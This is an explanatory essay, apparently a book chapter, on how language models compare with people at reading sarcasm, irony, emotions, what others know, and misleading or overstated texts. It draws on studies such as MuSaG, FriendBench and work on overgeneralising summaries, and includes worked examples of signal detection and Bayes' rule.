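The story about the siblings and the groceries described the older sibling's tone as confident, but ordinary transcripts usually leave out tone, facial expressions and timing. When someone says "Great, another meeting", listeners use pitch and emphasis to decide whether the speaker means it, and an eye-roll would make the sarcasm obvious. A long pause before "I'd love to come" can suggest reluctance.

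A model is at less of a disadvantage reading a text message than reading a transcript of a phone call, because the recipient of the message couldn't hear the sender's voice or see their face either. The message also loses less meaning, because the sender wrote it knowing that the recipient would see only text. A sender who worries that a joke will look like an insult can add an emoji or exaggerate to make it obvious that they are joking.

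### Sarcasm with and without the voice

In *MuSaG*, Scott, Züfle and Niehues (2025) compared how well people and models detect sarcasm from words, voices and faces. They took 214 short statements from four satirical German television shows. Three people watched each clip with the sound on, and their majority vote decided whether the statement was sarcastic. People also judged the statements from the transcript, the sound or the silent video alone.

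People did best with the sound, then the transcript, then the silent video, while models did best with the transcript. These are F1 scores, averaged over sarcastic and non-sarcastic statements, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only commercial model in the study. Random guessing gets about 52.

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 81.7 |
| Sound | 67.0 |
| Silent video | 60.5 |
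| Transcript and sound | 86.9 |

The recording contains every word in the transcript, so a model that understood speech perfectly should have done at least as well with it. Gemini did much worse with the recording alone but slightly better with both, which suggests that it could use information in the voice once it had a reliable transcript. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) found that adding sound helped models catch sarcasm they had missed in the text but also led them to find sarcasm that wasn't there.

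Some sarcasm is clear from the words alone because it is exaggerated. For example, one presenter wonders what "as a rule" means, and whether it applies only when the sun is in conjunction with Jupiter. In another clip, the presenter says that the politician Markus Söder answered a rival seriously and without getting personal. People who read this recognised it as sarcasm, but Qwen3-8B, a small model that did well overall, did not. Nothing in the sentence is exaggerated, so the readers presumably relied on what they knew about Söder.

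### Irony, hints and faux pas

Written stories can make irony clear without tone of voice by describing a situation that doesn't fit the remark. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used stories to test theory of mind, the ability to track what other people think, know and want. They compared two OpenAI models and Meta's Llama 2 with 1,907 people. About 50 people took each of the main tests, and the rest took part in follow-up experiments.

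GPT-4 did significantly better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining stories that involve things like misdirection. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than people on irony. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain GPT-4's results, because the irony test wasn't already public and GPT-4 did about as well on newly written hints and stories as on the published ones.

The ranking reversed on the test of detecting faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no. GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't make this clear, which counted as wrong, and it scored well below people. Llama 2 scored above people, with a perfect score in all but one of its 15 sessions.

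When Strachan and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, it gave the right answer for every story. In its earlier replies, GPT-4 had apparently made the right inference but did not state it as its answer. Those replies resemble the "not specified" answers it gave about the garage sale.

Llama 2's advantage came from response bias. The key question was whether the speaker knew the relevant fact, and the correct answer was "no" in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would get full marks. To check for this, the researchers wrote new stories in three versions. The speaker seemed not to know the fact in one and seemed to know it in another, while the third gave no indication either way. People and GPT-4 changed their answers to match. Llama 2's answers did not differ significantly between the second and third versions, and in every version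 of every story it answered that someone had said something they shouldn't have.

When the story gave no indication either way, GPT-4 said it was unsure in 42 of 90 answers (47%), compared with 28 of 303 (9%) for people. GPT-4's caution seems more reasonable, since the story doesn't settle the question. People may be too quick to decide what someone knew, which could also lead them to take offence at an innocent remark.

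All three models are now old, and the stories were much tidier than real conversations. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?* notes the same limitation of a separate study that used tests of emotional understanding.

### Tracking what other people know

The tone of a message can depend on what the sender knew. If the recipient was fired on Monday, "Hope you're having a great week!" is friendly from someone who hasn't heard the news and tactless or cruel from someone who has.

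Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, tested newer models on this with 500 stories averaging 93 words. In one, Mark throws a stick into the trees for his dog, Rufus. Rufus stops beside a badly injured person, out of Mark's sight. Mark calls him, but he doesn't come back. The reader must choose whether Mark will look for Rufus or call an ambulance. Mark doesn't know about the injured person, so he will look for Rufus.

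People answered 92% of these questions correctly. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 69% and GPT-5.4 got 61%, where guessing would get 50%. When Yang and colleagues told the models to pay attention to what the character knew, their accuracy rose by an average of 15 percentage points, and the best score reached 85%. So the models could often work out what a character knew, but they didn't reliably use it unless told to. Someone asking a model about a message could likewise ask it to consider what the sender knew when they wrote it.

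The human score comes from only two annotators and 50 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Some models may also have been predicting the plot, since a writer who mentions an injured person probably intends Mark to find them. Those models would have misunderstood the question, although the annotators weren't told to focus on Mark's knowledge either.

In a harder task with 1,000 longer stories, readers had to say whether a character had used information they couldn't have. Half the stories contained such an error. People got 76% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 68%. GPT-4o was strongly biased toward accepting stories. It accepted 92% of the sound ones but caught only 10% of the flawed ones. Gemini 3 Pro was strongly biased toward rejecting them, accepting 28% of the sound stories and catching 86% of the flawed ones. Both models were right only slightly more than half the time overall.

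*CogToM* (2026), which tested 22 models including GPT-5.1, also found uneven results across 46 kinds of theory-of-mind test. None of these studies tested the latest models.

### Inferring a storyteller's feelings

The characters in these stories are fictional, so the writer or the annotators decide what they think and feel. Researchers can ask real people what they think or feel, and empathic accuracy is how closely someone else's guess matches their answer.

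*It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) describes a method that the psychologist William Ickes and colleagues developed in the early 1990s. Researchers film someone talking, then have that person watch the recording, pause it whenever they remember having a thought or feeling, and write it down. Other people watch the recording up to each of those moments and guess what the person wrote. Their guesses are scored against the speaker's own account, which most tests of implicature don't use. But speakers can forget what they felt or be unwilling to admit it, and a viewer who noticed more than the speaker reported would lose points.

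Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of videos in which people told emotional stories from their own lives. They compared the models with 127 students, who either read the same transcripts or watched the videos. The models matched or exceeded the students at inferring the storytellers' emotions, both overall and for positive and negative emotions separately. Unlike the models, the students who watched the videos could see and hear the storytellers.

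The students presumably didn't know the storytellers, and a friend might have done better, but the result is still strong evidence that models can recognise feelings from words about as well as people who have much more information.

Scores for empathic accuracy depend on how researchers calculate them. *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person*, a separate study, uses two established measures. In one, the storyteller and the viewer both rate how positive or negative the storyteller felt at each second of the video, and the score is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. Viewers score well on this measure by noticing when feelings change. A viewer who consistently overestimates how happy the storyteller felt can still get a perfect score if the ups and downs match.

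The other measure compares ratings of 12 emotions. An exact match earns 8 points, and each step of difference loses one:

score = 100 × (sum of 8 − |viewer's rating − storyteller's rating|) / 96

People gain points on this measure for recognising which emotions are absent. If a storyteller gives three emotions the highest rating and the other nine the lowest, a viewer who gives all 12 the lowest rating will miss everything the storyteller felt but still score 75. A high score is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the measure is more useful for comparing readers of the same story.

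Earlier research on people makes the transcript result less surprising. Hodges and Kezer review an experiment in which people who heard a recording were about as accurate as people who also saw it, and both groups did better than people who saw the video with the words obscured. In another experiment, from 2007, people who read a transcript did worse than people who heard the recording but better than people who watched silent video. Losing the words therefore reduced accuracy more than losing only the voice. *No evidence for disruption of empathy and mentalizing by face coverage in multimodal settings* (Landmann, Straub and Böckler, 2025) also found no sign that covering a speaker's face interfered with understanding them when other cues were available.

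A reader can also judge emotions accurately by knowing how people usually feel. Hodges and Kezer describe a study of new mothers in which people who guessed stereotypical thoughts, such as being short of sleep and loving the baby, were more accurate because the mothers often had those thoughts. Models have learned from a huge number of descriptions of births, funerals and break-ups, so they may be particularly good at this. Giving a model only a one-line summary of each story would show how much of its accuracy came from such generalisations. They would help least with unusual reactions, such as feeling mostly relieved at a parent's funeral.

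Models also seem to be good at judging the tone of written support. *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (Northwestern University, 2026) reports that three models judged empathy in text conversations almost as well as experts and much better than ordinary people. This is a different skill from inferring how someone felt, but it is relevant to anyone who wants to know whether a reply sounds cold.

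### Telling friends from strangers

Some social information comes mainly from how people talk. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and models could tell from a 20-second clip whether two people already knew each other. Of the 96 pairs, 48 were strangers and 48 were friends, relatives, partners or colleagues.

Each pair discussed a question such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Girard and colleagues chose this activity because it gave friends little reason to mention their past and strangers little reason to introduce themselves, so any difference between friends and strangers would have to come mostly from how they talked. Earlier studies had found, for example, that friends' laughter overlaps more and that people who feel connected reply to each other faster.

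Of the people who judged the clips, 94 read transcripts, 94 listened, and 92 watched with sound. Each person judged about a third of the pairs, and the human crowd's answer for each pair was the majority vote of 25 to 35 people. The researchers also tested 26 models, counting the same system separately for each format and reasoning setting.

| Format | Average person | Human crowd | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
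| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Sound | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

People given only transcripts did no better than guessing. The best of the nine models, GPT-4o mini, was not significantly better than chance either (p = 0.26). If all nine had been guessing independently, there would have been about a 70% chance that at least one did this well.

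Hearing the conversation helped both people and the best models. Adding the picture raised the average person's accuracy by another 4.5 percentage points, a reliable gain, but the highest model score stayed at 66.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 63.5% to 66.7% when it could see the speakers, while Gemini Pro fell from 66.7% to 57.3%.

The crowd scored higher than the best model on video and lower in the other two formats, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The crowd had the advantage of combining many people's judgements. The best model scored about ten points higher than the average individual on sound and six points higher on video. Most of the models scored close to chance, however, so this doesn't mean that a typical model is better than a typical person.

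Individual people didn't differ much in ability either. Accuracy depended far more on the pair than on the rater, and raters' scores on a social intelligence questionnaire didn't predict how well they did with sound or video. The same pairs also tended to be difficult for both people and models.

### Accuracy and response bias

GPT-4o mini scored 56.2%, but it was strongly biased toward answering "stranger", which it did for 82 of the 96 pairs even though only half were strangers. It correctly identified 44 of the 48 pairs of strangers (91.7%) but only 10 of the 48 pairs who knew each other (20.8%).

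A score of 91.7% on strangers is therefore not evidence that the model was good at recognising them, because a model that answered "stranger" every time would get 100%. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two categories apart, called d′, from a preference for one answer, called c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here H is the share of familiar pairs that the model called familiar, and F is the share of strangers that it called familiar. The function z converts each share to a position on a normal curve, where 50% is zero and lower shares are negative. A d′ of zero means the model cannot tell familiar pairs from strangers. A c of zero means no bias, and a positive c means a bias towards "stranger".

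GPT-4o mini's hit rate (H) is 20.8% and its false-alarm rate (F) is 8.3%. The corresponding z-scores are about −0.81 and −1.38, which give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.57 and a response bias (c) of 1.10. Girard and colleagues report 0.54 and 1.06 because they apply a small correction for extreme scores. People's c was much lower, within about 0.2 of zero in every format.

On video, the best model and the human crowd had almost the same d′ (1.12 and 1.16), but the model was biased towards answering "stranger". Without that bias, the same d′ would have given it an expected accuracy of about 71%, close to the crowd's 71.9%. The best model on sound would have reached about 73%. So these models could tell the pairs apart better than their accuracy suggests, and some of the remaining difference from people was in how much evidence the models needed before answering "familiar".

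The biases seem specific to particular models rather than based on shared knowledge of how common strangers are in real recordings. Favouring "stranger" might be sensible if most recorded pairs were strangers, but some models strongly favoured "familiar", and Mistral's Voxtral gave that answer for every pair.

### When words are enough

Models did very well from transcripts in Oded and colleagues' study and no better than chance in FriendBench. Oded and colleagues' storytellers were describing emotional events from their own lives, so they had good reason to put their feelings into words. The pairs in FriendBench were talking about flying and invisibility, and the researchers had deliberately removed most of what could be learned from the words.

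The most likely explanation is that a model needs little beyond the words when people state their feelings, but a transcript leaves out what they conveyed only through their manner. "I was so embarrassed that I left early" tells a reader most of what they need to know. "Yeah, it was fine" might mean that the evening was pleasant, dull or awful, and even a better reader couldn't necessarily tell which from the words alone.

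Transcripts of the FriendBench clips may still contain useful evidence. Girard and colleagues mention earlier research in which people used richer vocabulary and more complex grammar with partners they knew, and a stronger model might detect such patterns. The OpenAI models that read the transcripts were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which were already old. The two studies also used different tasks, so other differences between them could have contributed to the results.

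Ickes's method could test this explanation directly. Researchers already rate how closely each thought a speaker reported matches what the speaker was saying aloud at that moment, and people are more accurate when the match is close. If models with transcripts did as well as people who heard the recording when the match was close, but worse when it was poor, the lack of audio would explain the difference. If they did as well as people in both cases, the transcripts would have revealed more of the speakers' thoughts than the speakers meant to express.

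## What reading comprehension leaves out

A reader can grasp a text's literal content, implications and tone without judging whether the text is right. In *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (1956), the psychologist Benjamin Bloom and colleagues sorted the aims of teaching into six levels: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. Comprehension consists of translation (putting a message into other words), interpretation (seeing how its parts fit together, as in a summary) and extrapolation (working out consequences the author didn't state). Spotting an unstated assumption belongs to analysis, and judging whether an argument is good belongs to evaluation.

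PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, defines reading more broadly. Its 2018 framework separates locating and understanding information from evaluating and reflecting on it. Evaluating and reflecting include judging whether a source is credible and deciding what to make of conflicting sources.

Most reading tests that researchers give to models don't measure whether a model can judge if a passage is true. Shultz and colleagues gave GPT-4 law school practice passages, including one pair in which the first passage attributes global warming to human activity and the second to natural cycles. GPT-4 answered all seven questions about the pair correctly, but a reader can explain what both passages claim without knowing which is right.

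### A misleading advertisement

Consider this invented advertisement:

> Last winter, 200 office workers joined our BrightVit programme and took one tablet a day. Of those who completed it, 90% had no colds. Flu season is coming. Give your family the same protection.

A perfect restatement would include the 200 workers, the daily tablet and the 90%. A reader who also drew the right inferences would realise that the writer sells BrightVit and is suggesting that the tablets prevented colds and will work against flu, and that readers should buy them. Both the restatement and the inferences about what the writer meant would be correct even if the tablets were useless.

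The most important words are "of those who completed it". If only 100 people finished, the 90 who had no colds were 45% of the 200 who joined, and people who caught a cold may have been more likely to drop out. The advertisement also leaves out how many similar workers avoided colds without the tablets. If that was also 90%, the trial gives no sign that BrightVit worked. The advertisement then extends its claim from colds to flu and from office workers to families, without evidence for either. Whether to buy the tablets also depends on things outside the text, such as their price.

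Some of this criticism uses the same reasoning as ordinary comprehension. A reader of Grice's reference letter asks why the teacher mentioned only English and attendance, and a reader of the advertisement can ask why the company counted only the people who finished. But a critical reader doesn't assume the writer is being cooperative.

People often fail to read this way. In the 2018 PISA results, fewer than one in ten students across OECD countries could distinguish fact from opinion using indirect clues about the content or source. A current model would probably find most of the flaws in the advertisement if asked. It is less clear whether a model will notice such flaws when asked to summarise a text or answer a question about it.

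### Summaries that claim more than their source

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category of people or things, used the present tense, or recommended an action.

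One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and added a general claim about safety.

The table shows what share of 100 medical abstracts, and of the models' summaries of them, had at least one broad conclusion. The accuracy request was an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

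| Text | Simple request | Accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made overgeneralising worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies made them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. Reducing the randomness of the models' output to the minimum cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. None of the three Claude models tested differed significantly from the original abstracts in how broadly they generalised, so summarising with a language model doesn't inevitably lead to overgeneralising.

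The measure is strict about tense. For the four older models, the number of summaries counted as newly broad equals the number that switched from past to present tense, in all eight combinations of model and request. Some of these switches seem harmless. In one abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one type of extra heartbeat, and GPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them, which many people would consider a fair paraphrase.

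Tense affects how broadly readers interpret a finding, but only modestly. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 18 research conclusions from 432 people and from 100 chats with ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek. Compared with unqualified present-tense claims such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events," past-tense claims were rated as applying less widely, by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. Laypeople generally thought the conclusions applied more widely than most scientists did, and the two models gave even higher ratings. A summary that removes a scientist's qualifications may therefore reach readers who are already inclined to interpret the finding too broadly.

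To compare models directly with human writers, Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 full-length medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' conclusions weren't significantly broader than those of the original articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts'. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for instance, that odds ratio would imply about 68% for the models, not 4.85 times as many.

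The models did worse than a demanding human baseline, specialists writing for other specialists. A university press office has more reason to exaggerate, and an ordinary reader might leave out more of the limitations. The comparison did not include Claude, and all the models it tested are now old.

A language model that reads only a paper's abstract can summarize it accurately and still give a user too much confidence in the result if the abstract overstates it. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an OpenAI model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than the discussion sections of the same papers. The ratings may themselves reflect some of the weaknesses language models have in judging scientific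 claims.

### Drawing a conclusion from many sources

Combining sources is harder than summarising one, because the reader has to decide how much weight each deserves. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied research reports from seven AI systems. It uses "smoothing" to mean drawing a conclusion that has some support in the cited sources but is stronger or broader than they justify as a whole.

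In one method, an AI agent searches the cited documents for evidence that supports a claim, while another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The evidence is then grouped by topic, and a judge scores the claim for smoothing, from 1 (none) to 5. In one example, a report concluded that one approach to generating images was more promising than another. A cited paper reported that people preferred the images from its model, which used the first approach, but that the model scored lower on an automatic test.

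Singha Roy and colleagues treat a claim as materially misleading if it scores 3 or more. On one set of research questions, 27% of the claims by OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 scored that high, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Google's Gemini Deep Research. Claude's careful summaries of single abstracts in 2025 therefore did not guarantee that a later Claude model would combine sources carefully.

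Failing to read the sources may explain part of the problem. But GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited and was still one of the two systems with the least smoothing, so the differences between systems must have other causes too. The method may also be somewhat harsh, since the second agent's job is to find objections and few one-sentence conclusions can mention every exception. The scores compare only AI systems, so they don't show whether people would write more careful reports from the same documents.

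Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that whether readers can recover what a summary leaves out matters more than how much it leaves out. A summary of the BrightVit advertisement could reasonably omit the number of workers, but omitting "of those who completed it" would hide the main reason to distrust the result.

### False premises and false beliefs

A question can also contain a mistake. Psychologists have long known that when people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most answer "two" instead of rejecting the question, even if they know the story is about Noah.

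Models can fail in a similar way. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave five models requests that wrongly treated two names for the same drug as different drugs. One request said that Tylenol had newly discovered side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead. Acetaminophen is the active ingredient in Tylenol. The models could match the names when asked, yet some complied with every one of these requests. The models refused more often when told that they could refuse, and when told to recall the relevant facts first.

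These were older models, but a much stronger one has shown the same problem. The *BrokenMath* test (2025) asked models to prove subtly false versions of problems from that year's mathematics competitions. GPT-5, the best model tested, produced a "proof" of the false statement 29% of the time. Neither study gave people the same tasks. The Moses example suggests that people would make some errors of this kind, though probably not on the same questions.

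A reader also needs to separate what someone believes from what is true. "Mary knows that the train is late" implies that the train is late, but "Mary believes that the train is late" doesn't. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about distinctions like this.

In one task, a user states a belief and asks the model whether they hold it. If someone writes "I believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Do I believe that?", the answer is yes, although the belief is false. GPT-4o answered 98.2% of such questions correctly when the belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Many of the errors probably came from a tendency to correct the user, which would be useful if the user had asked whether the wall is visible but doesn't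 answer whether they believe it is.

The newer models in the study did much better with false beliefs attributed to a third person (95%) than with the user's own false beliefs (62.6%). Someone who asks a model about a friend's message is usually asking about a third person's beliefs. But the same user might also say "I think she's angry with me". The model then needs to recognize that the user believes this without assuming it is true.

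Judging evidence also requires distinguishing between evidence that a treatment doesn't work and a lack of good evidence either way. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 sometimes confused the two and that it overstated weak evidence. When asked whether a type of shoulder surgery improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy, GPT-5 reported from the research that there were no randomised trials, but it didn't take this into account in its conclusion and answered "yes" instead of "no evidence".

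Sometimes the evidence a reader needs isn't in the text. The education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew found that professional fact-checkers quickly left an unfamiliar website to read about it elsewhere. Historians and Stanford students tended to stay on the page and were more easily misled. So some of the people who did badly were excellent at understanding the text itself.

### Picking out what matters

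An accurate reader can still emphasise the wrong things. Models seem fairly good at finding the main points of a single article, where the author has usually made them prominent. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* compared ChatGPT's notes on publications with people's notes and found no difference in how well they captured the main points, but ChatGPT's notes tended to contain worse errors. ChatGPT was also more likely than people to comment on a publication's quality and context, though some of those comments were inaccurate.

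Deciding what matters is harder when nobody has written the conclusion yet. The research group Epoch AI tested this with tasks from its own work, such as planning research and writing short reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each attempted 11 tasks once in October, with about the same context as a new employee. They did best on well-defined work such as coding and worse on tasks that required judgement, including interpreting results.

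*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra allowed them to generate too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although a fault in its own experiment had caused them. The 22% was accurate, so GPT-6 Astra would have correctly answered a reading-test question about the failure rate despite misinterpreting what the failures meant.

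Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that as of November, newer models still struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks, and that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for its employees. Those employees are professional researchers doing their own jobs. Most adults would presumably fail to meet that standard too, so the result doesn't show that models are worse than typical people at judging what matters.

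### Whether correct answers show understanding

Some researchers doubt that models understand text even when they answer questions about it correctly. The best-known argument is in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between those forms and what people use them to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, because communication is usually about something outside language.

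Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, but has never seen anything they describe. It eventually cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well, but then the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus couldn't give useful advice, because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

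On this view, a high score on a reading test is weak evidence of understanding, because the system may have found patterns in the wording that happen to lead to the right answers. The systems that Jia and Liang fooled by adding a single sentence had done something like this. Better evidence would come from tasks that connect words to things outside the text, such as following written instructions in an unfamiliar situation.

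The argument doesn't apply straightforwardly to current models. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with other information, and developers now train many models on images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running computer programs. Bender and Koller also gave the plea about the bear to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless replies, but current models can give sensible advice. A defender could say that the newer models have simply seen more text about bears. But if any correct answer can be explained this way, the argument no longer predicts which questions a model will get wrong.

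Shultz and colleagues take the opposite approach, treating inference and generalisation as evidence of understanding in both people and models. They point out that classic experiments counted the ideas people could write down from memory after reading a paragraph, which mixed up understanding with memory. Drawing a conclusion that the text doesn't state is a better test of understanding.

One example is a passage about Indigenous land claims in Canada. Only customs from before British sovereignty count as evidence, but the relevant written records all date from after colonisation, so the reader has to infer that courts need to consider oral tradition. In another passage, the reader has to combine several remarks about Roy Lichtenstein's work to figure out why he painted as he did. If a student answered these questions and explained the answers well, most teachers would say that the student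 had understood the passages.

This is a reasonable standard, but a student's correct answers are also evidence of other abilities. Teachers know from long experience that a student who can explain a difficult passage can usually also notice an absurd premise or recognise a failed experiment. The same assumption is much less safe for models. GPT-5 got every reading question right on a new law school admission test, yet it also "proved" false mathematical statements and overstated medical evidence. A model's score is good evidence that it can answer similar questions about new texts, but weaker evidence that it has the other abilities a person with that score would normally have.

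The dispute over form and meaning would be easier to settle if each side predicted particular errors. Morosi and colleagues come close, arguing that models should favour literal readings over what a speaker would normally mean because they don't learn language through experience of the real world. Many models in their study of "if" sentences did so, but others took a sentence about John's hunger and pizza in the oven to mean that whether there was pizza depended on whether he was hungry. A bias towards literal readings can't explain that error, because those models went beyond the literal meaning where people usually don't.

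## What a close friend knows that the words do not say

In most of the tests so far, people and models had to interpret someone they had never met. In the calculation about Ann and her guests, the listener assumed that Ann chose her words as any informative speaker would. A close friend can replace that general assumption with knowledge of how often Ann feels a certain way and how she words it when she does.

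### Adding the person to the calculation

Suppose some friends are going out for the evening, and Maya texts one of them, "I'm fine, go without me." She may simply want a quiet night, or she may be hurt that the others made plans before asking her. Suppose also that she is hurt one time in five when she turns down an invitation. Bayes' rule gives the chance that she is hurt this time:

P(hurt | words) = P(words | hurt) × P(hurt) / (P(words | hurt) × P(hurt) + P(words | not hurt) × P(not hurt))

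A stranger who knew the one-in-five figure but not how Maya talks would have no reason to think these words more likely in one case than in the other. If the stranger gives them a probability of 0.3 in both cases, the answer is (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.20. Any other figure would cancel out too, so the words don't change the stranger's belief.

A friend might know from experience that Maya uses these words with probability 0.6 when she is hurt and 0.1 when she isn't. For the friend, the probability that Maya is hurt, given her words, is (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.60.

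The friend's advantage comes from knowing Maya's habits, not from reading the message more carefully. The message contains no evidence of those habits, so even a stranger who knew English perfectly would have no way to get from 0.20 to 0.60. A language model that receives only the message has the same problem.

Shared history can also change the starting probability. A friend who knows that the others left Maya out last month too might put the chance that she is hurt at 0.5 before reading the message. The same message would then raise that chance to 0.86.

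A friend can also learn something from the words Maya didn't use. Suppose she has three usual ways of declining:

| Maya's words | Probability when hurt | Probability when not hurt | Friend's belief that she is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm fine, go without me" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| "Not tonight, I'm shattered" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| "Have fun, send photos!" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Knowing all this would improve the friend's average score only slightly. A friend who guessed "hurt" after the first message and "not hurt" after the other two would be right 84% of the time, compared with 80% for a stranger who always guessed "not hurt". But the friend would notice 60% of the occasions when Maya was hurt, while the stranger would notice none. Researchers who reported only the share of correct answers could easily miss this advantage.

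The example also assumes that the stranger knows Maya is hurt one time in five, which a stranger normally wouldn't know. According to *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy*, people who know someone less well judge that person's personality more by what they believe about people in general. If most people mean "I'm fine" literally, a stranger will probably assume Maya does too, and will often be wrong.

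### Where friends have an advantage

Stinson and Ickes (1992) used Ickes's filming method to compare pairs of male friends with pairs of male strangers. Each man guessed what his partner had been thinking and feeling during their interaction. The friends' accuracy scores were roughly 50% higher than the strangers', according to the review of this research in Pollmann and Krahmer's *How Do Friends and Strangers Play the Game Taboo* (2017). If the strangers had scored 20 out of 100, for example, the friends would have scored about 30.

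The friends' advantage came mainly from inferring thoughts about events in another place or time. For example, a man who goes quiet when someone mentions weddings may be remembering a particular wedding, and a friend who was there has some chance of guessing which one. The advantage did not come from having similar personalities or being more involved in the conversation.

Pollmann and Krahmer point out that this was not quite a test of communication, because the men didn't know that anyone would have to guess their thoughts. Strangers might have made themselves clearer if they had known.

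Hancock and Ickes (1996) found that a friend had no advantage when listening to someone's first conversation with a stranger. People who have just met have to explain themselves from the beginning, so these conversations presumably contained little that only a friend would understand.

Knowledge may not fully explain a friend's advantage, because people can also pay more attention to those they care about. *Inferring the Emotions of Friends Versus Strangers* reports three studies in which East Asians were more accurate than European Americans about their friends' emotions but less accurate about strangers'. The researchers had predicted this because they thought people in Eastern cultures were more concerned with what close others feel and less concerned with what strangers feel. If their reasoning is right, how large a friend's advantage is depends partly on how much effort people make to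 understand strangers.

Friends also write differently for each other. Fussell and Krauss (1989) asked people to describe 30 abstract line drawings for a friend. Four weeks later, participants tried to match descriptions to drawings. They did better with descriptions their friend had written for them than with descriptions a stranger had written for someone else.

This experiment shows that a message is harder to use when the writer had another reader in mind. Other researchers have cited it as evidence that friends communicate better than strangers, but Pollmann and Krahmer explain that it isn't, because nobody in it wrote a description for a stranger.

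People can deliberately use knowledge they share with a friend to keep others from understanding them. Pollmann and Krahmer describe one experiment in which people hid a message to a friend in a letter so that strangers couldn't identify it, and another in which people referred to landmarks in ways an eavesdropper couldn't follow. An eavesdropper may be able to tell from two people's laughter that they know each other, but not what they are referring to.

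### Where friends do no better

Friends seem to have little or no advantage over strangers when anyone could work out the answer. Schober and Carstensen (2009) had married couples and pairs of strangers describe unfamiliar things to each other, such as abstract shapes and photographs of children they didn't know. The couples' shared history gave them little to draw on for this task, and they were no more accurate than the strangers and needed as many words.

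Pollmann and Krahmer chose the game Taboo because a shared past could help players. One player describes a word without using five obvious clues. For "Johnny Depp", the forbidden words included "actor" and "pirate". A stranger can still mention one of his films, but a friend can also write, "He is my favorite person in the world."

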